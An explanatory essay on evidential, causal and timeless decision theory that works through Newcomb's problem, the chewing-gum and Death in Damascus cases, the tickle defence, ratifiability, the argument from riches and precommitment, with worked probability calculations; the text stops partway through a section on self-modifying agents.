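# Evidential, causal and timeless decision theory in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

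## Newcomb's problem and two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each act will lead to. The standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the act with the highest total. This advice leaves open which probability to use. In most everyday choices the candidates are equal, so it doesn't matter. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in which they differ, and hundreds of thousands of dollars depend on which one the agent uses.

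Two theories have dominated the dispute. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act with the best expected effects. Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a third theory in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it is running, wherever that computation runs. TDT takes most of its machinery from CDT but gives the same answer as EDT to Newcomb's problem, so it is hard to follow without understanding both.

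### The problem

Two boxes stand in front of an agent. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a Predictor, a being or process that forecasts the agent's choice, put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the Predictor is very reliable. In Yudkowsky's version, the Predictor has already left to play its next game, and the agent has watched a thousand earlier games, some with one-boxers and some with two-boxers, in which the Predictor was right every time.

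| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through Martin David Kruskal, a mutual friend at Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Slate, borrowing a word from the *Journal of Philosophy*, calls what followed "Newcombmania". Nozick returned to the problem in a 1974 essay and a 1993 book, both listed in Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

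The two principles in Nozick's title support opposite conclusions. At the time, most philosophers knew decision theory in Richard Jeffrey's form, which values an act by averaging its possible payoffs, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief that it will get that payoff if it performs the act. *Preface to this edition* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) describes Nozick's article as presenting a conflict between Jeffrey's rule and the principle of dominance.

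### Two arguments

The argument from dominance supports taking both boxes:

1. The Predictor has already acted. The opaque box is full or it is empty, and nothing the agent does now will change which.
2. If it is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000.
3. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing.
4. Suppose one act has the better result in every possible state of the world, and the choice has no causal influence on which state obtains. Then the agent should prefer that act.
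5. So the agent should take both boxes.

Yudkowsky illustrates the force of the first premise by imagining that the opaque box has no back and that a friend stands behind it, able to see inside but not to signal. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, the person choosing can have either the contents of that box or the same contents plus $1,000.

The fourth premise needs its words about causal influence, because without them the principle would justify bad reasoning. A student might observe that she would rather have spent the week at the beach if she is going to pass the exam, and also if she is going to fail. Both comparisons are true, but they give her no reason to go to the beach, because studying affects whether she passes.

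The argument from expected value supports taking one box:

1. The Predictor is right about nearly everyone, one-boxers and two-boxers alike.
2. The agent has no reason to think itself an exception. So on the supposition that it takes only the opaque box, that box very probably holds the million, and on the supposition that it takes both, the opaque box is very probably empty.
3. The worth of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act.
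4. By that measure one-boxing is worth nearly $1,000,000 and two-boxing little more than $1,000.
5. So the agent should take only the opaque box.

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on most of the premises in these two lists. Both can accept that the Predictor is reliable, that people who take one box usually find a million dollars in it, that the contents are already in place, and that $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. They disagree about the fourth premise of the first argument and the third premise of the second. A one-boxer who wants to keep some principle of dominance can restrict it further, so that it applies only where the states are *probabilistically* independent of the acts. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the acts but not probabilistically independent of them, so the restricted principle does not apply. A two-boxer will answer that Jeffrey's way of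 weighting payoffs confuses what an act indicates with what it causes.

Nozick favored taking both boxes in 1969, but he was not very confident that he had given people who would take only one box a reason to change their minds. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Nozick suspected that an adequate solution would have to go much deeper than he had gone.

### Expected utility and conditional probability

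To state the disagreement exactly takes a small amount of mathematics.

A *utility* is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky's example is an agent who assigns 5 to vanilla ice cream, 10 to chocolate and 0 to getting nothing. A 30% chance of vanilla has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is higher than the 0.1 × 10 = 1 for a 10% chance of chocolate. But a 90% chance of vanilla has an expected utility of 4.5, which is lower than the 5 for a 50% chance of chocolate. In Newcomb's problem, counting each dollar as one unit of utility does little harm.

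The *conditional probability* of x given a, written p(x | a), is the probability that x holds once one takes a as known. It is defined as p(x and a) divided by p(a). If fifty people take one box, fifty take both, and the Predictor is right about 90% of each group, then 45 of the one-boxers and five of the two-boxers find the million. So p(full | one-boxing) is 45/50, or 90%, and p(full | two-boxing) is 5/50, or 10%.

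The Predictor has to be accurate both about players who take one box and about players who take both. If every past player took one box, a perfect record is no evidence of predictive ability, since a Predictor who filled the box every time without predicting anything would have had the same record.

Conditional probabilities can be calculated in either direction. In the example, 45 of the 50 people whose opaque box was full were one-boxers, so a full box is as good evidence of one-boxing as one-boxing is of a full box. The figures don't show which of the two influences the other, or whether either does.

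### Causal diagrams and interventions

A *causal diagram* is one way to supply the missing information that CDT needs. The diagrams come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, author of *Causality* (2000). Each variable is a point, an arrow from one point to another represents direct influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

Yudkowsky explains causal diagrams with the example of a slippery pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. Each variable has probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables whose arrows lead into it. The probability of any complete situation is the product of the relevant probabilities, one for each variable. Say there is a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance of no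 rain in summer, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, a 99% chance that the pavement is wet with the sprinkler on and no rain, and an 80% chance that a wet pavement is slippery. The probability of all five together is 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.80, a little under 5%.

An *intervention* sets a variable directly, as when somebody wets the pavement by emptying a bucket over it. Rain and the sprinkler then no longer determine whether the pavement is wet, so we remove the arrows that lead into "wet" and the corresponding factor (the 0.99), and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Probabilities calculated from the altered diagram are probabilities *given that we do* something, usually written p(x | do(a)).

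The difference can be large. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, that rain always wets the pavement, and that something else wets it on 10% of the dry days. The pavement is then wet on 28% of days, and someone who *sees* a wet pavement should put the probability of rain at 20/28, about 71%. Someone who has just *made* the pavement wet with a bucket should leave it at 20%, because the bucket doesn't affect whether it rains and, since the person knows where the water came from, the wet pavement is no evidence of rain.

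Statistics alone can't determine the second number. The same record of rainy days and wet pavements could fit the hypothesis that rain wets pavements, that wet pavements cause rain, or that some hidden factor causes both, and these hypotheses make different predictions about the bucket. So a causal decision theorist needs a view about what causes what, which an evidential decision theorist does not.

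The causal structure of Newcomb's problem is not in dispute. Yudkowsky's diagram starts with the agent's state of mind early in the morning. One path leads from there to the Predictor's forecast and then to the contents of the opaque box. Another leads to the agent's act an hour later. No arrow connects the act to the box. The act and the box's contents are correlated because the agent's earlier state of mind causes both.

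### The two formulas

With a for an act, x for a possible outcome, u(x) for its utility, and Σ for a sum over all the outcomes, the two theories value an act as follows:

EDT: value of a = Σ u(x) · p(x | a)

CDT: value of a = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the act with the highest value, as each theory calculates it. Yudkowsky paraphrases the evidential rule as taking the actions you would be glad to hear you had taken, and the causal rule as taking the actions you expect to have a good physical effect on the world.

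CDT is older than Pearl's diagrams. In a 1978 paper, Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual conditional, a statement of the form "if the agent were to do a, x would result". The two versions agree on Newcomb's problem, because the opaque box would hold the same contents if the agent took the other box as well. The older version assumes that we can tell which of these conditionals are true. Pearl's method lets us work them out by cutting arrows in a diagram, provided that someone has already supplied the diagram.

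Suppose the Predictor watches the agent choose, then fills the opaque box if and only if the agent left the transparent one behind. An arrow now runs from the act to the box. An intervention on the act erases only the arrows leading *into* the act, so this one remains and p(full | do(one-boxing)) equals p(full | one-boxing). The two formulas therefore give the same values, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box. The statistics could be exactly those of the original problem, where EDT gives the same advice but CDT recommends taking both boxes because the act doesn't affect what is in the opaque one.

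### The numbers at 90% accuracy

Let the Predictor be right 90% of the time about one-boxers and 90% of the time about two-boxers. EDT's values are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $799,000.

In CDT, intervening on the act does not change the probability q that the box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is.

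| Agent's probability that the opaque box is full (q) | One-boxing under CDT | Two-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |

The first row applies to an agent who is almost sure that it will take both boxes. This agent should also think that the Predictor very probably foresaw this, and so should put q close to 10%. The two theories then agree that two-boxing is worth about $101,000, but they disagree about one-boxing, the act the agent expects not to perform. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $900,000, because nine in ten of the people who do it get the million. Under CDT, it is worth about $100,000, because if this agent were to leave the transparent box behind, the opaque one would still very probably be empty.

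How good does the Predictor have to be before EDT recommends one box? Write r for its accuracy, the same for both kinds of player. One-boxing has the higher value when

r × $1,000,000 > r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000, so the condition becomes r × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. EDT is therefore indifferent at an accuracy of 50.05% and recommends one-boxing above it. More generally, EDT recommends one-boxing when the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which here is one in a thousand. If the visible sum were $500,000, the required accuracy would be 75%. The threshold would also be somewhat different for an agent who did not value every dollar equally. None of these changes affects CDT's recommendation to two-box,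 as long as the agent prefers more money to less.

So the Predictor doesn't have to be superhuman. With the usual sums, a friend who guesses people's choices very slightly better than a coin toss is enough. That makes it less surprising that realistic versions of the problem might arise outside philosophy. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of the same title, suggests monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas as possible examples.

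The size of the gap also matters to anyone who cannot decide between the theories. Yudkowsky credits Nozick with the proposal that a prudent chooser compute both values and combine them with some weighting. At 90% accuracy EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, so a chooser who gives EDT a weight of more than 1 in 800 will take one box. It may not make sense to add values from two rival theories as if they were on a common scale, and a convinced two-boxer has no reason to do so.

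### How philosophers divide

In the PhilPapers Survey of late 2020, 1,071 professional philosophers answered the question "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of them accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and almost all the rest gave some other answer. The other 714 respondents skipped the question or reported that they did not know the problem well enough.

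Specialists lean more heavily towards two boxes. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The group is small, and its members may have held their view before they entered the field. But they also know the cases that count against EDT, such as one in which chewing gum is a sign of a disease that it does not cause, and these cases probably explain part of their preference. One-boxers reply that they end up rich. They see the case for two boxes, in Yudkowsky's words, as "the cleverest argument ever devised for predictably losing $999,000".

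### What the disagreement is about

An evidential and a causal theorist who have the same desire for money, face the same Predictor with the same track record, and accept the same diagram will still choose differently. They even agree on the values of p(full | one-boxing) and p(full | do(one-boxing)), since both follow from facts they share. They disagree about which of these probabilities should multiply the $1 million when an agent calculates the value of one-boxing. The evidential theorist uses the first, the probability that the money is there given that the agent leaves the transparent box behind. The causal theorist uses the second, which equals the probability that the money is already there, because leaving $1,000 on the table will not put it there.

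## When an act is evidence of something it does not cause

In Newcomb's problem, people who follow the evidence usually get the million, which counts in EDT's favour. Causal theorists answer with other cases in which following the evidence looks foolish. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, describes the whole class as problems in which you see your acts as "mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could". The class includes Newcomb's problem, since taking one box is a symptom of a full box, and a case about chewing gum, where most people's intuitions favour CDT.

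### The chewing-gum case

Yudkowsky imagines a study in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Gum itself is protective, because the saliva from chewing it can kill the bacteria that form the abscesses. Chewers die less often than abstainers among people with the gene, and also among people without it:

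| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Nozick's 1969 article already contained examples with this structure. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) added one about King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often do this and often lose their thrones. But their ignoble bearing provokes the revolts, and sending for the woman would not make his bearing worse. In another common version, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless and a single inherited condition causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoids that version because smoking does cause cancer, and people's existing beliefs about a conclusion tend to affect how they judge the argument for it.

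The table doesn't show how many chewers carry the gene, so a comparison of the two theories needs some further assumptions. Let half the population carry it, along with 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers. These shares are illustrative and are not Yudkowsky's. (He does give overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers, but no mixture of carriers and non-carriers could produce those rates from his table, where at most 89% of chewers and at least 11% of abstainers die.)

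Under EDT, the agent uses the share of carriers among people who do what she is considering. Her chances of dying are then:

Chewing: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Abstaining: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

Under CDT, she treats chewing as an intervention, so her chance of having the gene stays at 50% whatever she does:

Chewing: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Abstaining: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

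If she cares only about survival, she should abstain according to EDT and chew according to CDT. The 61-percentage-point gap in the EDT figures comes from differences between the people who chew and those who abstain, not from the effect of gum. Gum lowers a carrier's risk by ten points and a non-carrier's by three, and the 6.5-point benefit in the CDT figures is the average of the two. An agent who follows EDT therefore gives up a protective treatment because taking it would be evidence that she is a carrier.

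The stakes can make EDT sensitive to very weak correlations. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works through a case about toxoplasmosis, an infection that cats carry and that might make infected people fonder of cats. Let s be the small pleasure of adoring cats and B the harm of the symptoms. CDT recommends adoring cats for any positive s, since doing so does not cause the infection. EDT recommends it only if

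s/B > p(symptoms | adoring cats) − p(symptoms | not adoring cats)

If the symptoms are a thousand times as bad as the fondness is pleasant, EDT advises against it whenever the difference in probability is more than a tenth of a percentage point. Altair objects to EDT setting any such condition.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT, properly applied, does not give this bad advice. In his argument, known as the *tickle defence*, the gene presumably makes people chew gum by giving them a craving. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the gene, and chewing gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them spontaneously combust. Someone who notices that she wants grapes may as well eat them, because eating them tells her nothing more about whether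 she has the gene.

Suppose that 90% of people with the craving carry the gene, and that among them, those who chew gum are no more likely to carry it than those who abstain. An agent who feels the craving then has an 80.9% chance of dying if she chews and a 90.2% chance if she abstains, so EDT now recommends the gum. It would also recommend the gum to someone without the craving. The defence requires only that the craving screen off the gene from the act, so that once she knows whether she has the craving, her act gives her no further evidence about the gene. This can hold even if the craving leaves her uncertain whether she has the gene.

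The name comes from a thought experiment that Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes, in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. She will rarely have anything so convenient, so Eells appealed to a "metatickle", a proposition that describes her beliefs and desires. Call it T, and let A be chewing and G the gene. If the gene can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires, then

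p(A | T and G) = p(A | T and not G)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so it follows that

p(G | T and A) = p(G | T and not A)

Once she knows T, her chance of having the gene is the same whether she chews or not. The acts then differ only in the protection that gum gives.

The algebra is sound, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the common cause works entirely through beliefs and desires, and not through, say, a weak will or a habit of reasoning badly. Eells thought that the cause would have too little influence on how a rational agent decides to matter. The second is that the agent knows what her beliefs and desires are. People are often wrong about their motives, and in the gum case a small error can change what EDT recommends. If, after introspection, she would still put her chance of having the gene at 54% on learning that she had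 chewed and 46% on learning that she had abstained, then EDT gives a 51.7% chance of death for chewing and 51.5% for abstaining, and so recommends abstaining.

Eells proposed that an agent who can't observe her own desires make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about herself, and reconsider. Each new decision is more evidence, so she keeps reconsidering until further reflection stops changing her mind. Yudkowsky objects that this requires her to assign probabilities to her own decisions and sometimes to revise them sharply, with no guarantee that the process ends.

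### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed a related repair to the evidential theory he had founded. As Khan explains it, the agent should maximise news value as she expects to estimate it *after* she decides. An act is *ratifiable* if she still rates it at least as highly as the alternatives once she has decided on it.

The test relies on a gap between deciding and doing. Someone who has decided to abstain might still put the gum in her mouth, through a slip or a last-minute change of heart, and she can ask what would follow if she did. Jeffrey's assumption is that her final decision already contains all the evidence about the gene. With the same shares as before, the results are:

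| What she has decided | Chance of the gene | Chance of dying if she chews | Chance of dying if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| To chew | 90% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| To abstain | 10% | 16.1% | 19.8% |

She would much rather learn that she was in the second row. But chewing is safer in that row too, so a decision to abstain fails the test and a decision to chew passes it.

The same test favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An agent who has decided to take one box should be confident that the opaque box is full, but taking both would still be worth $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, taking both is again worth $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

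This result depends on the Predictor forecasting decisions rather than movements. If it can also foresee slips, reaching for the second box provides evidence about the prediction that the decision alone did not, and the calculation no longer holds. Some problems also have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, which Khan takes from Gibbard and Harper, Tereza learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow, in whichever city he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her and the journey −1. Death's predictions are 99% reliable. If she has decided to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If she has decided to flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9. Neither act is ratifiable, because once she has decided on one, the other is worth more.

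Under plain EDT, she should stay, since Death will probably find her either way and staying saves her the journey. CDT has more difficulty, because its advice changes as she becomes more confident about what she will do. Gibbard and Harper accept this instability as correct. Some later causal theorists recommend using a chance device that sends her to Aleppo a little less than half the time. So making EDT agree with CDT would not always be an improvement.

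### Why a self-aware evidentialist may take both boxes

The tickle defence implies that EDT recommends two-boxing, which is awkward for anyone who likes EDT for recommending one-boxing. If the Predictor works from the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are, then her act gives her no further evidence about the opaque box. The probability that it is full is the same whichever choice she makes, so she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. Eells accepted this conclusion. Most decision theorists at the time thought that two-boxing was rational, so, as Yudkowsky points out, they counted it in the defence's favour.

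A further question is whether deliberation would actually lead an evidentialist to two-box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, complains that Eells and Jeffrey described the end of deliberation without properly explaining how anyone gets there. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had tried to model the process, using an agent whose probability of taking both boxes moves continuously towards whichever act EDT currently values more. As she approaches certainty about either act, her act gives her less evidence about the box, and the gap between p(full | one-boxing) and p(full | two-boxing) shrinks to zero.

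Suppose an agent starts out undecided. The million is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so one-boxing looks better and her probability of two-boxing falls. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, the difference between the two probabilities of the million shrinks. When it reaches one in a thousand, it is worth exactly the $1,000 in the other box, and deliberation stops. She is nearly sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms puts it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent who starts out sufficiently confident that she will take both boxes ends up certain of it. EDT therefore agrees with CDT for some starting points and not for others.

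Huttegger solves this by making the gap between the two conditional probabilities independent of how certain the agent is about what she will do. In his model, the two probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever she currently expects to do, and once equal they stay equal. An agent who begins by leaning towards one box keeps learning about herself as she deliberates. At some point the gap falls below one in a thousand, two-boxing becomes the better act by EDT's own standard, and her probability of taking both boxes rises to certainty. Huttegger shows that this happens from essentially any starting point.

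Huttegger's model is coherent, but its result depends mostly on the assumption that the correlation vanishes. EDT can agree with CDT only if the act stops being evidence of a state it does not cause, and Huttegger builds that into the rules of deliberation. He accepts that the theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices. Khan applied the same framework to Death in Damascus and found that agreement there depends on further, more questionable assumptions about how the correlation disappears.

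### Ahmed's defence of EDT

Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He holds that only what an act is evidence of matters in choosing it, and that it makes no practical difference whether the act causes the outcome or is merely a symptom of it. Although this seems to commit him to giving up the gum, he uses the tickle defence for problems with a common cause, such as the smoking lesion. If the defence works, EDT gives the intuitive advice in those cases, so they are not counterexamples to it.

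An evidentialist can rely on the tickle defence for gum and still take one box if the evidence differs in the two cases. The medical statistics describe a mixed population, most of whom never thought about their cravings. They are therefore weak evidence about whether, among people who feel the same craving and have read the same studies, those who chew are more likely to have the gene. The Predictor's record, however, is supposed to be good even for players who know their own minds and have thought hard about the problem. If it is, self-knowledge does not screen off the act from the prediction. This conflicts with Eells's view that the cause works only through beliefs and desires. But two people can want money equally and still choose differently because they reason differently, and a good Predictor would take that into account.

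Causal theorists reply that EDT then gives the right advice about gum for the wrong reason. Gum protects everyone in the table, including people with poor insight into their own desires, yet EDT may advise those people to go without it. CDT recommends chewing to all of them, however well they know themselves. In a 1981 paper, David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". James Joyce, another causal theorist, holds that rational agents act to bring about good results even when doing so is a bad sign. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, makes a similar charge using the example of a student who ought to study for a test but doesn't want to. Wells argues that she can't make it the case that she should not study, but that if EDT were true, she could, and doing so would sometimes be advisable.

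An evidentialist can accept that EDT's advice depends on what people know about themselves, since every theory of choice under uncertainty makes advice depend on what the agent knows. It is harder to explain why not knowing whether she has the gene should matter to someone who knows that gum would help her either way.

### Nozick's challenge

In 1969, Nozick asked one-boxers what difference between Newcomb's problem and the medical cases justifies treating them differently. One-boxers reject the dominant act in Newcomb's problem, even though taking both boxes pays more whatever the opaque one contains, but most of them would choose the dominant act in the medical cases. Gibbard and Harper answer that no difference justifies this, since Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon", and that an agent should choose the dominant act in both.

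Nozick allowed that the case for the dominant act is less clear in Newcomb's problem than in his other examples. He warned against using a clear case to force a decision in an unclear one that resembles it. Even if nobody can find a relevant difference, he thought, anyone who argues against one-boxing this way still has to explain why one case seems clear and the other doesn't.

An evidentialist who relies on the tickle defence would say that the gum case differs from Newcomb's problem in the strength of the evidence. But a causal theorist can remove that difference by supposing that the gene is as good a guide to chewing as the Predictor's forecast is to one-boxing, even among people who have examined their cravings and studied decision theory thoroughly. EDT then once again advises against chewing the gum. TDT recommends both chewing the gum and taking one box, so its defenders need a difference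 between the cases that doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation.

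## Whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test of rationality

That difference is worth looking for only if the one-boxers' million shows that they chose well, and causal theorists deny that it does. They agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they hold that the Predictor has set things up so that rational people never have a chance at the million.

### The argument from riches

One-boxers have long put their case as a taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why ain't they rich? Spelled out, the argument runs:

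1. On average, people who take one box leave with far more money than people who take both.
2. Anyone who faces the problem can work this out before choosing.
3. CDT nevertheless recommends taking both boxes.
4. When money is all that matters, a theory is mistaken if people who follow its advice foreseeably end up poorer than people who do the opposite.
5. So CDT is mistaken.

Two-boxers reject the fourth premise. Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays generously for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million was already missing when they chose. He prefers to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money comes before the act and the act doesn't cause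 it.

James Joyce gave the reply its best-known form in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes at length. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank accounts of people he expects to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refused the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel took it and is not. When Irene asks why, Rachel answers that she isn't the type the psychologist expects to refuse, so her account held no million and $1,000 was the most she could get. Rachel does wish she were more like Irene, because a million would then have been waiting for her. But she envies Irene's options without endorsing her choice, and would have taken the $1,000 even if the million had already been in her account.

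Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, says that people can do well because of their opportunities or because of their decisions, and that only their decisions reflect on their rationality. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, imagines a two-boxer who builds a new causal theory on a similar thought. The two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth they end up with.

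Lewis, though a two-boxer himself, did not think that the reply should move his opponents. He asked whether everyone, whatever their theory, has to accept that a good enough predictor can make irrationality pay, and concluded with regret that evidentialists do not. Suppose the Predictor changes sides and announces that it will leave the million for people who make whichever choice is irrational *by EDT's standard*. Lewis shows that nobody could set up such a problem:

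- If EDT favours two-boxing, then one-boxing is the irrational choice and the million goes to one-boxers. But an agent who knows this should, under EDT, take one box.
- If EDT favours one-boxing, the million goes to two-boxers, and EDT favours two-boxing after all.
- If EDT rates the two equally, neither choice is irrational and the Predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by the visible $1,000, so EDT does not rate them equally.

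A predictor can reward an evidentialist for acting irrationally only if she doesn't expect the reward, because under EDT, expecting a large enough reward for an act makes the act rational. Some of Lewis's listeners suggested an exception for an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes, since p(full | one-boxing) is then undefined. Lewis answered that someone who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

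He called the result a standoff because one-boxers can consistently go on thinking that their money proves them right, and two-boxers can consistently deny it. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument fails to settle the dispute.

### Rewards for choosing and rewards for reasoning

Yudkowsky tries to move past the dispute by asking what the Predictor rewards. He accepts that some problems are unfair, such as the Alphabetical Box, in which the large prize goes only to agents who pick an option because it comes first in alphabetical order. If two agents choose the same box, one for that reason and the other after comparing expected payoffs, only the agent who chose alphabetically gets the prize.

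Winning in the Alphabetical Box is not a good reason to choose alphabetically, because another Predictor could just as easily pay only those who pick the *last* option because it comes last, and no agent could win both prizes. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, makes the general point that for almost any two theories, someone can find a case where one does better on average than the other. His example is a series of choices in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causal theorists. Wells also has a problem in which he thinks the taunt works against EDT. So one-boxers can't rely on a single profitable case, and need a reason to count Newcomb's problem but not the Alphabetical Box.

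Yudkowsky's reason relies on two definitions. In an *action-determined problem*, the outcome depends on the agent only through acts it has already performed. Buying a sandwich is normally action-determined, because the customer gets the same sandwich for the same price whatever the shopkeeper expected. In a *decision-determined problem*, the outcome depends on the agent only through the choice it makes or would make in that problem. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the Predictor responds, before the agent acts, to what the agent would choose. The Alphabetical Box is neither, since the prize depends on *how* the agent arrives at its choice.

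In Newcomb's problem, how an agent reaches her choice doesn't affect her payoff. A good Predictor leaves the million for someone who takes one box because she is an evidentialist or because she dislikes carrying things. It would do the same for a causal theorist if she were going to take one box. On Yudkowsky's view, then, Rachel is wrong to complain that the psychologist favours irrational people. He required only that she refuse the thousand, and she could have done so for any reason.

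Yudkowsky also imagines an agent called Gloria, who in any decision-determined problem makes whichever choice brings the best result to those who make it. By definition, nobody does better than Gloria on these problems. Her method could be as crude as a list of problems with the best choice written beside each. So one agent can do as well as anyone can on every decision-determined problem, which would be impossible if the Alphabetical Box and its reverse were included.

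Part of the definition assumes nothing that a causal theorist denies. Everyone can agree on a table of what different people take home. For Newcomb's problem, the table needs only two rows, one for one-boxers and one for two-boxers, though with a fallible Predictor each row gives a set of odds. The Alphabetical Box needs more rows, because people who make the same choice get different amounts. This difference is a real answer to the charge that the Predictor punishes good reasoning.

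The problem is the word "depends". For a causal theorist, the money in Rachel's account depends on what she was like when the psychologist assessed her, not on what she does now. If she had refused the thousand on a whim at the last moment, she would have gone home with nothing. Her payoff therefore depends on both her earlier character and her present act, and only the act is still up to her. Describing her earlier character as "the choice she would make" treats the character and the act as one thing that she can settle now. The table doesn't establish that she can. Neither does the example of Gloria, since a causal theorist can admit that Gloria would get rich and still deny that rationality consists in being like her. The definition establishes that the Predictor shows no favouritism, but not that Rachel chose wrongly.

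### What a causal agent would do with a warning

Yudkowsky also argues that CDT fails by its own standards. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, by its own standards, it does not wish to have a different decision procedure. A CDT agent that expects to meet the Predictor is not reflectively consistent.

Suppose the agent learns on Sunday that the Predictor, which is 90% accurate, will examine it on Monday and offer it the boxes on Tuesday. On Sunday the agent can *precommit*, or bind itself in advance to a later act, for example by signing a contract that imposes a ruinous fine for touching the transparent box. The Predictor will take the contract into account on Monday, so signing it causally affects what the opaque box will hold. By CDT's formula, signing is therefore worth $799,000 more than not signing, the same margin by which EDT favours one-boxing, and the agent should be willing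 to pay up to that much for the contract. On Tuesday, with the prediction already made, the same formula implies that the agent should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to get out of it.

An agent that can edit its own program has no need of a contract. It can replace its decision procedure, and one might expect a CDT agent to install a program that always takes one box. In fact the program it has reason to write is odder. Say that it makes the change at seven o'clock:

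- If the Predictor examines the agent at eight, the new program affects the forecast. A program that takes one box will probably find the million, so CDT recommends writing one that does.
- If the Predictor examined the agent at six, nothing the agent writes at seven can affect the box. A program that leaves the transparent box behind then costs $1,000 and brings nothing in return, so CDT recommends writing one that takes both.

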